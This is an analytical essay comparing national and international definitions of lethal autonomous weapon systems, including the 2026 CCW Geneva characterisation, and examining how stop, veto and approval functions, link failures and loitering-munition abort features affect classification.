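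The government kept its definition. In Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*, a minister answered that the Geneva talks had not yet agreed on one. This was true, but the committee had asked only for a definition "the same, or similar" to the one used elsewhere, and adopting one did not require a formal international agreement.

When a second Lords committee reported on AI in weapons in December 2023, Britain had no operational definition of autonomous weapons. The committee proposed two definitions. A "fully" autonomous system can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force, and needs no further operator input after activation. A "partially" autonomous system has some decision-making autonomy in critical functions such as identification and engagement. *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), by the campaign group Drone Wars, describes the committee's members as coming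 entirely from the political and security establishment, so the proposals can hardly be attributed to opponents of the armed forces.

In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), UK ministers rejected both proposed definitions. They argued that campaigners and others tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, which would threaten British defence while Russia was at war in Ukraine. They also objected that the definitions were based on what a system could do and left out the controls on it, so a weapon whose users never let it act autonomously could be banned for its "underlying system potential".

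The complaint about potential is partly justified, because the committee's word "can" would make the roadside munition fully autonomous even if its owners had locked it to the approval rule. But different wording could solve that problem. The fear of a ban is more an argument against a treaty than against a definition. Without a definition, nobody can check a state's claim that it has no fully autonomous weapons. One speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) noted that the lack of a definition allows Britain to make that claim and to say that it does not intend to develop any.

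Britain welcomed the Geneva group's report in September 2026 and asked for a mandate that would build on it. Its statement did not include a British definition.

### The case for a narrow class

Supporters of a narrow definition argue that a ban should cover weapons that are both new and dangerous, and exempt the automatic defences that already protect crews and cities from attacks too fast for a person to approve each shot. The French committee lists defending military bases among the benefits of partially autonomous weapons, and the British government suggests that fighting at sea or high-speed air defence may justify more autonomy than fighting in a city. The French report AI for Humanity would exclude missile defences and torpedoes, and compares the weapons that worry the public to a car that can handle any situation as a person would.

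China adds that autonomy in one part of an attack does not make a weapon indiscriminate, so general bans could weaken legitimate defence without protecting civilians. A narrow ban is also more likely to win over the states with the most advanced weapons, which matters because the CCW works by consensus.

This is a strong argument against banning every weapon that selects its own targets, but a weaker one for a narrow definition, because a treaty can define a class broadly and ban only part of it, as the ICRC proposes. States that prefer a narrow definition are in effect assuming that the label will lead to a ban whatever the treaty's drafters intend, and the British government says so openly.

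### Does any weapon qualify?

China's list is the easiest to test, because it sets out separate conditions. The last weapon in the table is imaginary.

| Weapon | Lethal | No human control during the task | Nobody can stop it | Indiscriminate | Learns beyond expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, above a set weight | No |
| Radar-hunting drone without a radio link | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
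| Ship's automatic gun with a crew watching | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Learning drone with a recall signal | Yes | Only until someone recalls it | No | No | Yes |

The pressure mine comes closest to meeting the definition, with four of the five features. This is odd for a definition meant to single out new dangers. The learning drone is much nearer to what worries the public, yet it has only two of the features without qualification.

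No publicly known weapon meets all five conditions, and it is hard to see why an army would want one that did, since a weapon that kills regardless of its target and that nobody can stop is as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy. The law of war already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so China's ban would prohibit almost nothing that is lawful now. The learning condition is also difficult to verify, because inspectors could not establish that a weapon had exceeded human expectations until it had done so.

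A definition that no existing weapon meets can still be useful, because banning a weapon is easiest before armies depend on it. The blinding-laser protocol that China cites is a good precedent for acting early. But that protocol bans a device that engineers knew how to build, a laser designed to blind people permanently, and does not ban other military lasers. China's list doesn't match any comparable device.

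The French class also contains no weapons for now, but it is more useful than China's because a rule against such weapons would forbid something armies may be tempted to use. Software that extends its own mission is conceivable, and a commander might want it. The French committee acknowledges that going beyond the original limits could be an advantage in exceptional cases.

### What a stop button would change

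If a manufacturer added a radio receiver and a stop button to a weapon with all five of China's features, it would no longer be a lethal autonomous weapon under the 2018 paper, and rules on such weapons would not apply to it. Under the 2022 paper, the ban would not cover it, but it would still have to meet China's conditions for acceptable systems, including compliance with the law of war. Its owner's government would decide how to enforce those conditions. Neither paper requires anyone to watch the weapon or sets a minimum time that a person must have to press the button.

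Under Britain's former definition, the button would not affect whether the weapon counted as autonomous. Under France's, it might help to show that people supervise the weapon, but a machine that could change its mission without approval would still fail the other half of the test.

Being able to stop a weapon does not ensure that people will use it lawfully. In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Mako describes Russian drones that operators steer through fibre-optic cables, which an enemy cannot jam. The operators can call off an attack, yet Russian forces have used these drones to hunt civilians. Short-range drones of all kinds killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in the war in Ukraine in 2025. The attacks weaken Russia's argument that national forms of control and existing law give enough protection, though they do not show that the drones are autonomous, since people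 steer them.

### A narrow ban with wider rules

Supporters of a narrow ban can reply that the ban need not be the only rule. France (2024) attached to its submission a draft by Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway. The draft covers lethal weapons that, once activated, can identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further human intervention. This is close to the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, so the draft's scope is broad.

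Within that boundary, the draft would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. It would also ban weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering or whose effects people cannot limit, anticipate and control. States could use the rest if they reviewed their legality, tested them, trained their operators, preserved human control, and limited or otherwise controlled the weapons' targets, duration, area and scale of use. Adding a stop button could at most move a weapon from the banned group to the regulated one.

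The draft's regulated group contains real weapons, which answers much of the objection that the narrow class is empty. The group would include the radar-hunting drone and probably a ship's gun that classifies incoming missiles, although a navy might claim that its gun falls under the draft's exclusion of "automated systems." Simple mines would remain outside the group.

China's two categories look similar but would bind states much less, because each country would write its own rules for acceptable systems. Russia opposes sorting these weapons into "good" and "bad". France told the CCW meeting in September 2026 that the Geneva group's report had confirmed the combination of prohibitions and regulations.

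The ICRC's proposal would ban all autonomous weapons that target people, but the seven-state European draft would still let a state field one if it could show that the weapon distinguished soldiers from civilians and from those who had surrendered, and that a commander had set its mission.

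## The definition that states agreed in Geneva in 2026

On 4 September 2026 the members of the CCW agreed on a working definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, which they call a "characterisation". It covers weapons that can identify and attack a target by themselves, whether or not anyone can stop them. The Pentagon and the ICRC both classify weapons this way, but China does not. The states also agreed on an exception, which closely resembles the Pentagon's rule, for weapons sent against a particular group of targets chosen by people.

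The text came from the Group of Governmental Experts, a body open to all 128 CCW members. It works by consensus, so any member could have blocked the text. Its 2023 mandate, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The elements could therefore end up in a treaty or a political declaration. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and worked from a "rolling text" that its chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising.

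Just Security notes that the group's agreed conclusions, including this characterisation, have no legal force, though they could form the basis of a treaty or, if states follow them in practice and accept them as law, become customary international law.

### The draft of December 2025

In the draft of 18 December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a lethal autonomous weapon system was a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. The draft added three qualifications:

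- A system stays in the class even if an operator sets the parameters of its targets.
- It stays in the class even if someone uses it in a way that kills nobody, for instance to destroy equipment.
- States may later change the characterisation or exclude certain types of system.

Without the qualification about parameters, a government might argue that programming a weapon amounts to selecting its targets. A soldier who sets the roadside munition to respond to heavy vehicles has set a parameter, and the munition is still autonomous. This is close to the ICRC's idea of a weapon that fires when something matches a general target profile. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) had welcomed an earlier version of the definition because it broadly matched the scope the ICRC had proposed.

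Under the December draft, the roadside munition would be in the class if it followed the sensor-alone rule or the veto rule, but not if it could fire only with approval. Its classification would not depend on whether it used AI, learned from its surroundings or had an abort function. The draft left out three of China's five features: impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect and evolution.

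### What changed by September

When the chair opened the last session on 31 August, he said he had circulated a revised draft in June, a draft report in July and further suggestions in August, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. He reminded delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours. On the afternoon of Friday 4 September, he suspended the meeting, proposed that they "stop the clock", and called them back for 7.30 that evening to finish. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement on Saturday, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

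The characterisation is in paragraph 25 of the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The table compares it with the December draft and shows which rival view each part most resembles.

| Point | December 2025 | September 2026 | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the system | "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components | Weapons and components "operating together" | None of them; possibly wider than all three |
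| What the machine does | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | Pentagon and ICRC, with "identify" added |
| Harm | No mention of death in the main sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" | China, in part |
| The human role | No intervention "by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention "by a human being operating the system" | Pentagon and ICRC |
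| Users set only a kind of target | In the class | In the class | Pentagon and ICRC |
| Users determine a specific group of targets | No separate rule | Outside the class | Pentagon |
| An operator can stop the weapon | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | Pentagon and ICRC |

### "Identify" and "capable"

The Pentagon and the ICRC both define autonomous weapons by two functions, selecting a target and attacking it. The Geneva text adds a third, identifying the target, and a weapon must be able to do all three to qualify. States had argued over this for some time. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, records that the chair revised the opening section of the rolling text during the September 2025 session, and that delegations took up new wording from the ICRC a day later. Human Rights Watch is concerned that "identify" could narrow the class. For example, an analyst might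 study drone pictures and label a column of vehicles as hostile, and a munition might later pick one of them and attack it. The munition would have selected and attacked the target, but its owner could say that a person identified it.

The word "capable" removes much of this problem. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded several understandings of paragraph 25 before the group adopted it. He said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them. If the munition could have identified the vehicles itself, it is in the class even though an analyst identified them on this occasion.

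Some delegations wanted the definition to depend on what a weapon was "designed to" do, or on its primary function. Ireland objected that this would open a loophole. The chair recorded that the group had considered such proposals but not adopted them: "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." This was a clear success for those who wanted a broad class. This test is also stricter than the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which depends on what the weapon is "intended" to engage.

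It remains unclear whether the definition covers a simple mine. A pressure plate responds to weight, and a state that owns mines could argue that this is not identification. The ICRC would reply that matching a reading to a target profile is enough to count as identification under the definition. The chair's understandings do not settle this, and paragraph 25 is "without prejudice" to future understandings, as Türkiye's delegate stressed on the final day.

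### "Lethal"

The word "lethal" is in the group's mandate, so the chair could not easily drop it. Article 36 argued in 2024 that lethality is an effect of a weapon and not one of its characteristics. According to a UN transcript of the debate on 31 August, Panama's delegate said the word has no basis in the law of war, which also protects civilians from injury and protects their property. South Korea wanted the main sentence to mention lethal force or causing death. New Zealand worried that this could make the class of weapons too narrow. It said that if states did include the wording, they should specify that "lethal" refers to what the weapon can do and not to what happens each time someone uses it.

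The adopted text resembles New Zealand's fallback proposal. The main sentence now includes "loss of life", which South Korea's side can count as a gain, but the chair's reading of "capable" also applies to that phrase. The chair said that the main sentence and the accompanying subparagraph on effects had to be read together. An anti-tank munition that destroys an empty tank is therefore still a lethal autonomous weapon system, because it could have killed a crew.

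The change would affect weapons that cannot kill. It would exclude a device that only jams a drone's radio, and few people would object to that. It would apparently also exclude a machine that finds people by itself and injures them but cannot kill them. The ICRC's definition refers to force, not death, so it would cover that machine.

### Who counts as operating the system

The December draft referred to "a human operator", and the adopted text refers to "a human being operating the system". South Korea's delegate credited the United States with the phrase "human being". The new wording rules out the argument that a computer program could be the operator. In the Pentagon's directive, that point depends on one line of the glossary.

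The new phrase also drops the words "in the execution of these tasks", which in the December text tied human intervention to identifying, selecting and engaging a target. Without those words, a government might claim that a person who steers a drone by remote control is intervening, even if the drone picks its own targets. This reading seems strained, because the sentence is still about what the system can do to a target without a person, but it would have been easier to reject under the old wording.

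A network makes it harder to tell which people are operating the system. Suppose the roadside munition fires on a signal from a distant sensor, and an officer at another headquarters has to confirm each alarm before the signal goes out. The officer makes a real human decision about the target but may never have heard of the munition. It is unclear from the text whether that officer is "operating the system".

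### How much of a network is the weapon

The phrase "functionally integrated" was removed from the definition in the final week of the talks. The United States had suggested replacing it with a reference to components "whose integrative functions enable the system" to do its work. New Zealand was flexible about the wording as long as it conveyed that the weapon and its components operated together to identify, select and engage targets. The chair said the final wording meant the same as the old one and avoided terms that delegations might interpret differently.

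Aurel Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). On Sari's reading, functional integration limited the system to parts the weapon needs in order to work. A launcher qualifies, but a weather station that sends data to a missile battery does not, because the battery can fire without the data. Components can "operate together" much more loosely. In a large military network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may attack it, and these roles can change from one hour to the next. Nobody can then say in advance exactly which parts make up the autonomous weapon.

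Sari adds that the word "capable" could extend the definition to equipment that merely might contribute to an attack. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of new weapons, and it is unclear whether they would now have to review such equipment too.

Sari seems right about the wording, though the chair's statement is evidence that the group did not mean to widen the class. The looser wording may help those who want broad rules. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) observed that an earlier rolling text would not cover AI software that helps people choose targets. That is probably still true where a person approves each attack. But if an army connected the same software to a weapon that could fire without approval, the software would more easily count as part of the system under the new wording.

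### The exception for a specific group of targets

States bargained hardest over the first subparagraph of paragraph 25, which now contains two sentences. One keeps a system within the definition if people have set only a range of potential targets or their characteristics. The other excludes a system that attacks a specific target or "specific group of targets" that people have determined. Spain's delegate described the two sentences as a compromise between opposing positions.

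Germany's delegate noted that some delegations feared excluding fire-and-forget weapons would make the class too narrow, and said that Germany preferred a broad characterisation. Ireland, Brazil and Pakistan were among those concerned about the exclusion. Ireland's delegate explained that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the further it travels, and supported Brazil's proposal to add a reference to the time and circumstances of the attack.

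Delegates also argued about where to put the word "specific". The chair proposed "specific group of targets". The ICRC preferred "group of specific targets", and Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh agreed. Bangladesh's delegate thought the chair's version might let a weapon choose individual targets within a broad category, while the ICRC's made clear that a person had determined each one.

The definition kept the chair's word order, but he recorded an understanding that met part of the objection. Under this understanding, a specific group is one that "the personnel planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. If they name only a category or class and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the exclusion does not apply.

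This is almost the Pentagon's definition of a specific target group, so the United States got its own rule into the Geneva text. The ICRC did not get a requirement that people determine every individual target, and the understanding sets no limit on how old the human assessment may be. The understanding is also a statement by the chair, so a government that disliked it could later argue that only the words of the report count.

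The exception fits awkwardly with the emphasis on capability. A homing missile that can search for ships has the same capability whether its crew has picked out one frigate or fires it down a strait without choosing a target. The first sentence of paragraph 25 would include the missile in the class in both cases, but the exception would exclude it when the crew has picked the frigate. Whether the missile belongs to the class may therefore depend on the particular attack.

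### Stopping the weapon is a rule on use

Paragraph 25 has no condition about override, supervision or deactivation. A weapon that can attack without human intervention has that capability even if an operator is watching and could intervene. The characterisation therefore does not include China's position that a weapon people can stop is not a lethal autonomous weapon, although China joined the consensus.

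Elsewhere, the December draft listed the power to stop a weapon as one of several measures by which states "should" ensure human judgement and control. States should make sure that a weapon can be deactivated "in a timely manner and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a munition with a self-destruct timer and no radio link would satisfy the measure, although nobody could call off its attacks. The draft did not give operators a minimum time to react, or require that anyone supervise the weapon while it was active.

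The final report likewise covers control and human judgment in paragraphs on legal compliance, separate from the characterisation. The lack of a stop function might therefore count against the lawfulness of using a weapon, but adding one would not take the weapon out of the class. This separation follows the ICRC's structure, though the measure in the December draft was weaker than the limits the ICRC proposes.

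### Bargaining over human control

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Campaigners had long asked for "meaningful human control", a phrase that Russia rejects. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event during the last session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

The draft gave some detail on what control involves. Apart from deactivation, it said states should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command and limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. States should also prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning, and confine the weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". The phrase "military objects" might be read as discouraging the targeting of people, but it was a recommendation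 and much weaker than the ban on targeting people that the ICRC wants.

In March 2026 the United States proposed different language, "good faith human judgement and care". This describes how people behave when they use a weapon, not how much power they have over it, so it would fit the Pentagon's directive. But an honest, careful commander could meet this standard, launch a munition that nobody can recall, and have no way to respond when a bus appears on the road.

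The final report uses both ideas, under the heading "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript of a meeting the following week, the American delegate praised the paragraphs that explain the two concepts and how they relate. The report keeps the word "control", as campaigners wanted, and treats "judgment" as a separate idea, as the United States wanted. But Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly", which is compatible with Russia's view that limits set in advance are enough. Türkiye stated for the record that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

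### The late deletions

Austria told the same meeting that the result was well below its expectations. Its delegate complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of partly fundamental changes that a few delegations had brought forward at the last minute, without naming them. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control, and of ethical considerations, which the December draft had mentioned. France listed other missing elements:

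- legal reviews of weapons that someone has modified
- limits on a system's changing its own mission parameters
- technical details of testing
- ways of putting accountability into practice.

States seem to have dropped the limit on changing mission parameters very late. On the last afternoon, Türkiye was still recording its interpretation of a subparagraph about functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". A week later, France listed the absence of such limits among the gaps. This was a substantial loss for France because it considers a weapon fully autonomous when the weapon can change its mission without approval.

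The United States delegate said that some of the gaps remained because the group had not had enough time to agree on when states should review modified weapons or on further details of how existing law applies. This is compatible with the explanation that objections came late, since late objections are harder to resolve when time has run out.

Some changes weakened the text, but the wording on legal reviews appears to have become stronger. In the December text, states "should" conduct these reviews. Türkiye's statement suggests that this had become "must" by the last afternoon, though Türkiye insisted that it bound each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not reflect all the group's progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiations.

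### The conference in November

The CCW's Review Conference, which opened on 16 November, had to decide whether to start negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members, just over half, ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

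The talks failed just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, after an all-night session. The conference instead adopted a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that talks will continue until 2028. The new mandate is weaker than most members wanted but goes slightly further than the old one, which covered only the elements of an instrument.

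Bot Mutiny and Stanciuc attribute the failure to Russia, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to both Russia and the United States. In September, Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, because it considers existing law sufficient and expects autonomous weapons to help armies comply with it. It wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions". In its statement that month, the United States did not rule out an instrument. It asked for a mandate of several years, more detailed legal and technical work, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law.

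The American argument is partly persuasive because the characterisation still has gaps that a treaty would have to close, but states can close them while they negotiate. Ireland had called it "futile" to look for a watertight definition beforehand, and Austria had warned that another round of discussion would not resolve what the group had left open. Russia's objection is more fundamental, because further drafting could not answer it.

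Some of the omissions are already back under discussion. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's law and policy blog on 3 December, calls for revisiting a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The CCW works by consensus, so Russia or any other member can keep such a ban out of it until 2028 and beyond. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did with the Ottawa Convention, which neither the United States nor Russia ever joined. India, South Korea and South Africa warned in September against negotiating outside the CCW because it includes the major military powers.

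## Does the power to stop a weapon change its class?

Under China's definition, a weapon that someone can stop is never a lethal autonomous weapon. The Pentagon, the ICRC and the Geneva text classify such a weapon as autonomous unless it needs a person's approval to fire.

The table applies the four definitions to the munition that circles over an area and dives on any radar that matches its target profile. Suppose a manufacturer builds three versions, each of which can follow only one firing rule.

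| Definition | No stop function | Operator can veto | Operator must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Autonomous | Autonomous and operator-supervised | Semi-autonomous |
| ICRC | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Geneva, 2026 | In the class | In the class | Outside the class |
| China | Outside, unless it also strikes indiscriminately and learns | Outside | Outside |

France would call the first two versions partially autonomous, because a commander sets the mission for both. Russia's definition excludes ordnance, so it would probably cover none of the versions.

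A weapon's class can also depend on who is able to stop it. *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (2021), from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, defines lethal autonomous weapons narrowly. Once deployed, such a weapon has to carry out its mission without human intervention, and the machine itself must "have the ability to abort an engagement", for instance over civilian casualties. Under this definition, a machine is more likely to count as autonomous if it can call off its own attack. China's definition excludes any weapon that a person can call off.

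### What a stop function needs

The power to stop a weapon is useful only if the operator can tell when to use it. A munition that homes in on radar signals and carries no camera may report that it has found a match, but it can't show the operator whether a family lives next to the radar. The 2023 directive requires "transparent feedback on system status", which would cover the weapon's mode and the state of its link, but not necessarily what is in front of the weapon.

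The operator also needs enough time to look, decide and act, and a link that carries the command to the weapon before it fires.

Finally, the operator has to know what the weapon will do if they do nothing. An operator who believes a munition is waiting for approval, when it is counting down to fire, may wait for a clearer picture and so let the attack happen. The Department of Defense directive has improved on this point. The 2012 version called for controls that trained operators could readily understand, and the 2023 version adds the example of "clearly indicating what actions operators need to perform" and which ones the system will perform.

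If any of these is missing, the button does not give the operator a working veto. A government could still cite the button to argue that the weapon falls outside China's class, but the weapon would hardly qualify as operator-supervised under the Pentagon's definition.

### When the link fails

If the link fails, no command reaches the weapon, so an approval system holds fire. A veto system fires when its waiting time runs out, just as it would if the operator were asleep.

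Designers can avoid this by requiring a working link to the control station before the weapon fires. For example, the weapon could exchange a signal with the station every second and fire only if the latest exchange succeeded. It would still fire if the operator did nothing, but not if the operator was cut off.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the link is down a fifth of the time. When it works, the operator answers every alarm and correctly judges nine out of ten real alarms and nine out of ten false ones.

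| Rule | Share of real targets it fires at | Share of false alarms it fires at |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 72% | 8% |
| Veto | 92% | 28% |
| Veto that requires a live link | 72% | 8% |

With a perfect link, all three rules would fire at 90% of real targets and 10% of false alarms, so the link accounts for all the differences between them. The plain veto misses far fewer real targets than the other two, but it fires at more than three times as many false alarms. The last row matches the first only because this operator always answers. If the operator sometimes failed to respond while the link was up, the veto system in the last row would fire and the approval system would not.

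Jamming an approval weapon prevents it from firing, which was one reason the Joint Chiefs wanted Spider's battlefield override. A plain veto weapon stays armed when jammed, but its operator can no longer stop it. An army that expects heavy jamming therefore has a military reason to prefer the plain veto, even though it protects civilians least once jamming starts.

A link can also fail after the operator has approved an attack. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their data link, according to Just Security. The Pentagon would call the weapon semi-autonomous because a person had chosen the target, but nobody could call off the attack once the link was lost. An abort function on an approved attack is a veto, and it too stops working when the link fails. Many weapons that require approval at the start of an attack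 therefore depend on a veto for the rest of it.

STM, which makes the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, describes strike missions that an operator performs from start to finish. But a 2021 UN report on Libya's civil war described the drone's use against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. As Just Security recounts, some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, which STM disputes. The lack of a connection does not settle the question, because a drone can continue towards a target that a person picked before contact ended. One would have to know whether anyone had picked these targets.

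### The Pentagon's rule on lost communications

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, meaning aircraft, vehicles, vessels or spacecraft with no operator on board. If communications were "degraded or lost", the weapon must not select and engage targets that an authorised human operator had not previously selected.

An uncrewed aircraft that lost contact could therefore finish attacking a tank that its operator had chosen, but could not search for another. The rule reserved the choice of target for the operator but did not ensure that the operator could call off the attack afterwards. The earlier Switchblade 600's behaviour seems compatible with the rule.

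The rule does not appear in the 2023 text. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, goes through the revision paragraph by paragraph in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. He comments on the changes he considers most significant but does not mention the rule's omission.

The change may have little practical effect. A weapon that began choosing its own targets when it lost contact would have an autonomous mode, so it would normally need senior review. It could hardly use the exemption for supervised weapons, since nobody can supervise it without a link. The old rule was also only part of the conditions for skipping senior review, and officials could apparently approve a design that did not meet them.

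Still, the old sentence was a plain instruction to engineers about one foreseeable failure, and the remaining provisions are more general. The rule on engagements that overrun their intended time or area would make a weapon with a dead link stop once it passed those limits, because it could not get more operator input. But the rule would not stop a munition from attacking while it was still inside its valley and its permitted hour.

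Both versions of the directive list "communications degradation" as a possible cause of failure, and Human Rights Watch (2023) cites it as one of the risks that the Pentagon itself recognises. The revision added that minimising failure does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Scharre takes this to mean that the Pentagon does not expect zero failures. A designer could also cite the added wording to argue for a weapon that keeps engaging targets when communications fail, as far as the review allows.

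The wider exemption for supervised defences also made communications links more important. Under the 2012 version, as Scharre explains, people were normally on site and could shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. The Pentagon can now put a supervised defence such as Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval, and the operator then needs a working link to override it. Neither version has a specific rule on what a supervised weapon must do when its supervisor loses contact.

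### Counting the seconds

For a defence against missiles, the operator's time can be estimated with a simple formula:

time = (range at first track − range at the last useful moment to fire) / speed − system delay

The system delay is the time the equipment takes for processing and launching. Suppose a radar first tracks a missile 15 km away, the battery must fire before the missile comes within 3 km, and the delay is 8 seconds. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the 12 km between those points in 40 seconds, so the delay leaves the operator 32 seconds. These figures are illustrative.

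| Attack | Time for the operator |
|---|---|
| One missile at 300 m/s | 32 seconds |
| One missile at 1,000 m/s | 4 seconds |
| Eight missiles together at 300 m/s | 4 seconds each |
| One missile at 300 m/s, if the battery fires at 9 km to allow a second shot | 12 seconds |

The last row shows that the operator's time depends partly on the commander's choice. A commander who wants a second chance to hit the missile must give the operator 20 seconds less. Against the faster missile, firing at 9 km would leave the operator no time, because the missile covers the distance in 6 seconds and the equipment needs 8.

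A radar that tracks the missile at 18 km gives the operator 10 more seconds against the slower missile but only 3 more against the faster one. Halving the system delay adds 4 seconds in both cases, which doubles the operator's time against the faster missile.

An operator has the same amount of time to approve a shot as to veto it, but running out of time has opposite results. If the operator needs 8 seconds to judge each of the eight slower missiles, there is time to judge only four. Under an approval rule, the battery does not fire at the other four, which may hit the people it is defending. Under a veto rule, it fires at those four, even though nobody has checked whether one is an airliner. The speed that leads crews to use automatic modes is therefore also a reason to doubt that a veto gives much protection.

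The argument from speed is much weaker for a munition that searches for ground targets. Such a munition can usually keep circling while the operator looks again, and the main risk of waiting is that the target may move or hide.

### Calling off a loitering munition

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles while it or its operator looks for a target. In a post for the ICRC's law and policy blog, Bode and Watts (2023) argue that these weapons "set problematic precedents for human control over the use of force", but manufacturers present the power to abort as one of the weapons' main advantages.

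Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes both the Harpy and the Harop. IAI's *HAROP* (2025), a sales brochure, lists an endurance of nine hours and describes the Harop as able to find and identify targets in a designated area "without prior intelligence". The brochure also describes remote human-in-the-loop mission control and an attack that "may be aborted if required". An IAI press release adds that the operator can attack or abort in real time. Neither source states how late the operator can abort or what the Harop does afterwards. ArmsNet, an anonymous site, describes it as returning to loiter until the operator restarts the attack. This is weak evidence, though the behaviour would be plausible for an aircraft with fuel left.

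IAI made a bolder claim about a smaller munition, the Mini Harpy. In an announcement quoted by Janes, it promised operators control "up to the last moment, including cessation of attack at any stage". This cannot be literally true. The command takes time to arrive and the aircraft needs room to turn away, so there must be a point after which an abort comes too late.

Steve Gitlin, chief marketing officer of AeroVironment, the American company that makes the Switchblade, describes an attack in The War Zone's *We Talk Killer Drones and the Future of Unmanned Warfare*. The operator watches live video, marks a target on the screen and arms the weapon. The Switchblade then flies itself to the target and follows it if it moves. The operator is not steering, so calling off the attack means interrupting a flight that the weapon is controlling itself.

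The company calls this a "wave-off". Its data sheet for the small version, AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300* (2022), lists it alongside a "recommit capability", the power to attack again. The brochure for a later model, AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300 Block 20 Precision Loitering Munition*, adds "continuous Positive Identification" during the attack, which should help the operator notice a mistake in time to correct it.

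Accounts differ on how late operators can wave off an attack. Seapower says operators of the larger Switchblade 600 can abort "at any time" and then attack the same target or another one, several times if necessary. A company press release, *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (ASDNews, 2020), says only that operators can cancel an attack "within seconds of impact".

AeroVironment's patent *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle* supports the modest version. According to the patent, an ordinary missile has less and less room to change course as it nears its target, but this aircraft can break off its dive, return to searching and attack again. In some designs, the signal to break off has to arrive at least two seconds before the aircraft's closest approach to the target. At the patent's speeds of roughly 57 to 130 miles an hour, that is about 50 to 115 metres away. A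 patent covers designs that a company might build, so two seconds may not be the limit for any Switchblade in service.

The operator needs more warning than that. Take a drone with a two-second limit that flies at 50 metres a second. If the operator takes three seconds to notice a child and react, and the link delays the video and the command by a total of one second, the child has to be visible six seconds before impact, when the drone is 300 metres away. If the child steps out of a doorway when the drone is 200 metres away, the wave-off comes too late, however attentive the operator is.

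In the patent's design, onboard software can also break off the attack when it detects a change in the scene. The aircraft would make the same manoeuvre whether a person or the software triggered it, but only the person's command would be a veto.

IAI advertises a 50-kilogram munition that seeks both radar signals and visible targets. It has optional man-in-the-loop and "fully autonomous" modes, and an "abort and re-attack capability". It is unclear from the list of features whether the abort works in the autonomous mode. If it does, the Pentagon would class the munition in that mode as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, while China would not count it as a lethal autonomous weapon.

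The newest Switchblade 600 has some of the same features. According to AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2025), it can "autonomously detect and classify" vehicles, aircraft and vessels, and it has the wave-off. Its class under the Pentagon's definition would depend on whether an operator chose each target or the army let it attack whatever it had classified as hostile, since the wave-off would be the same in both cases.

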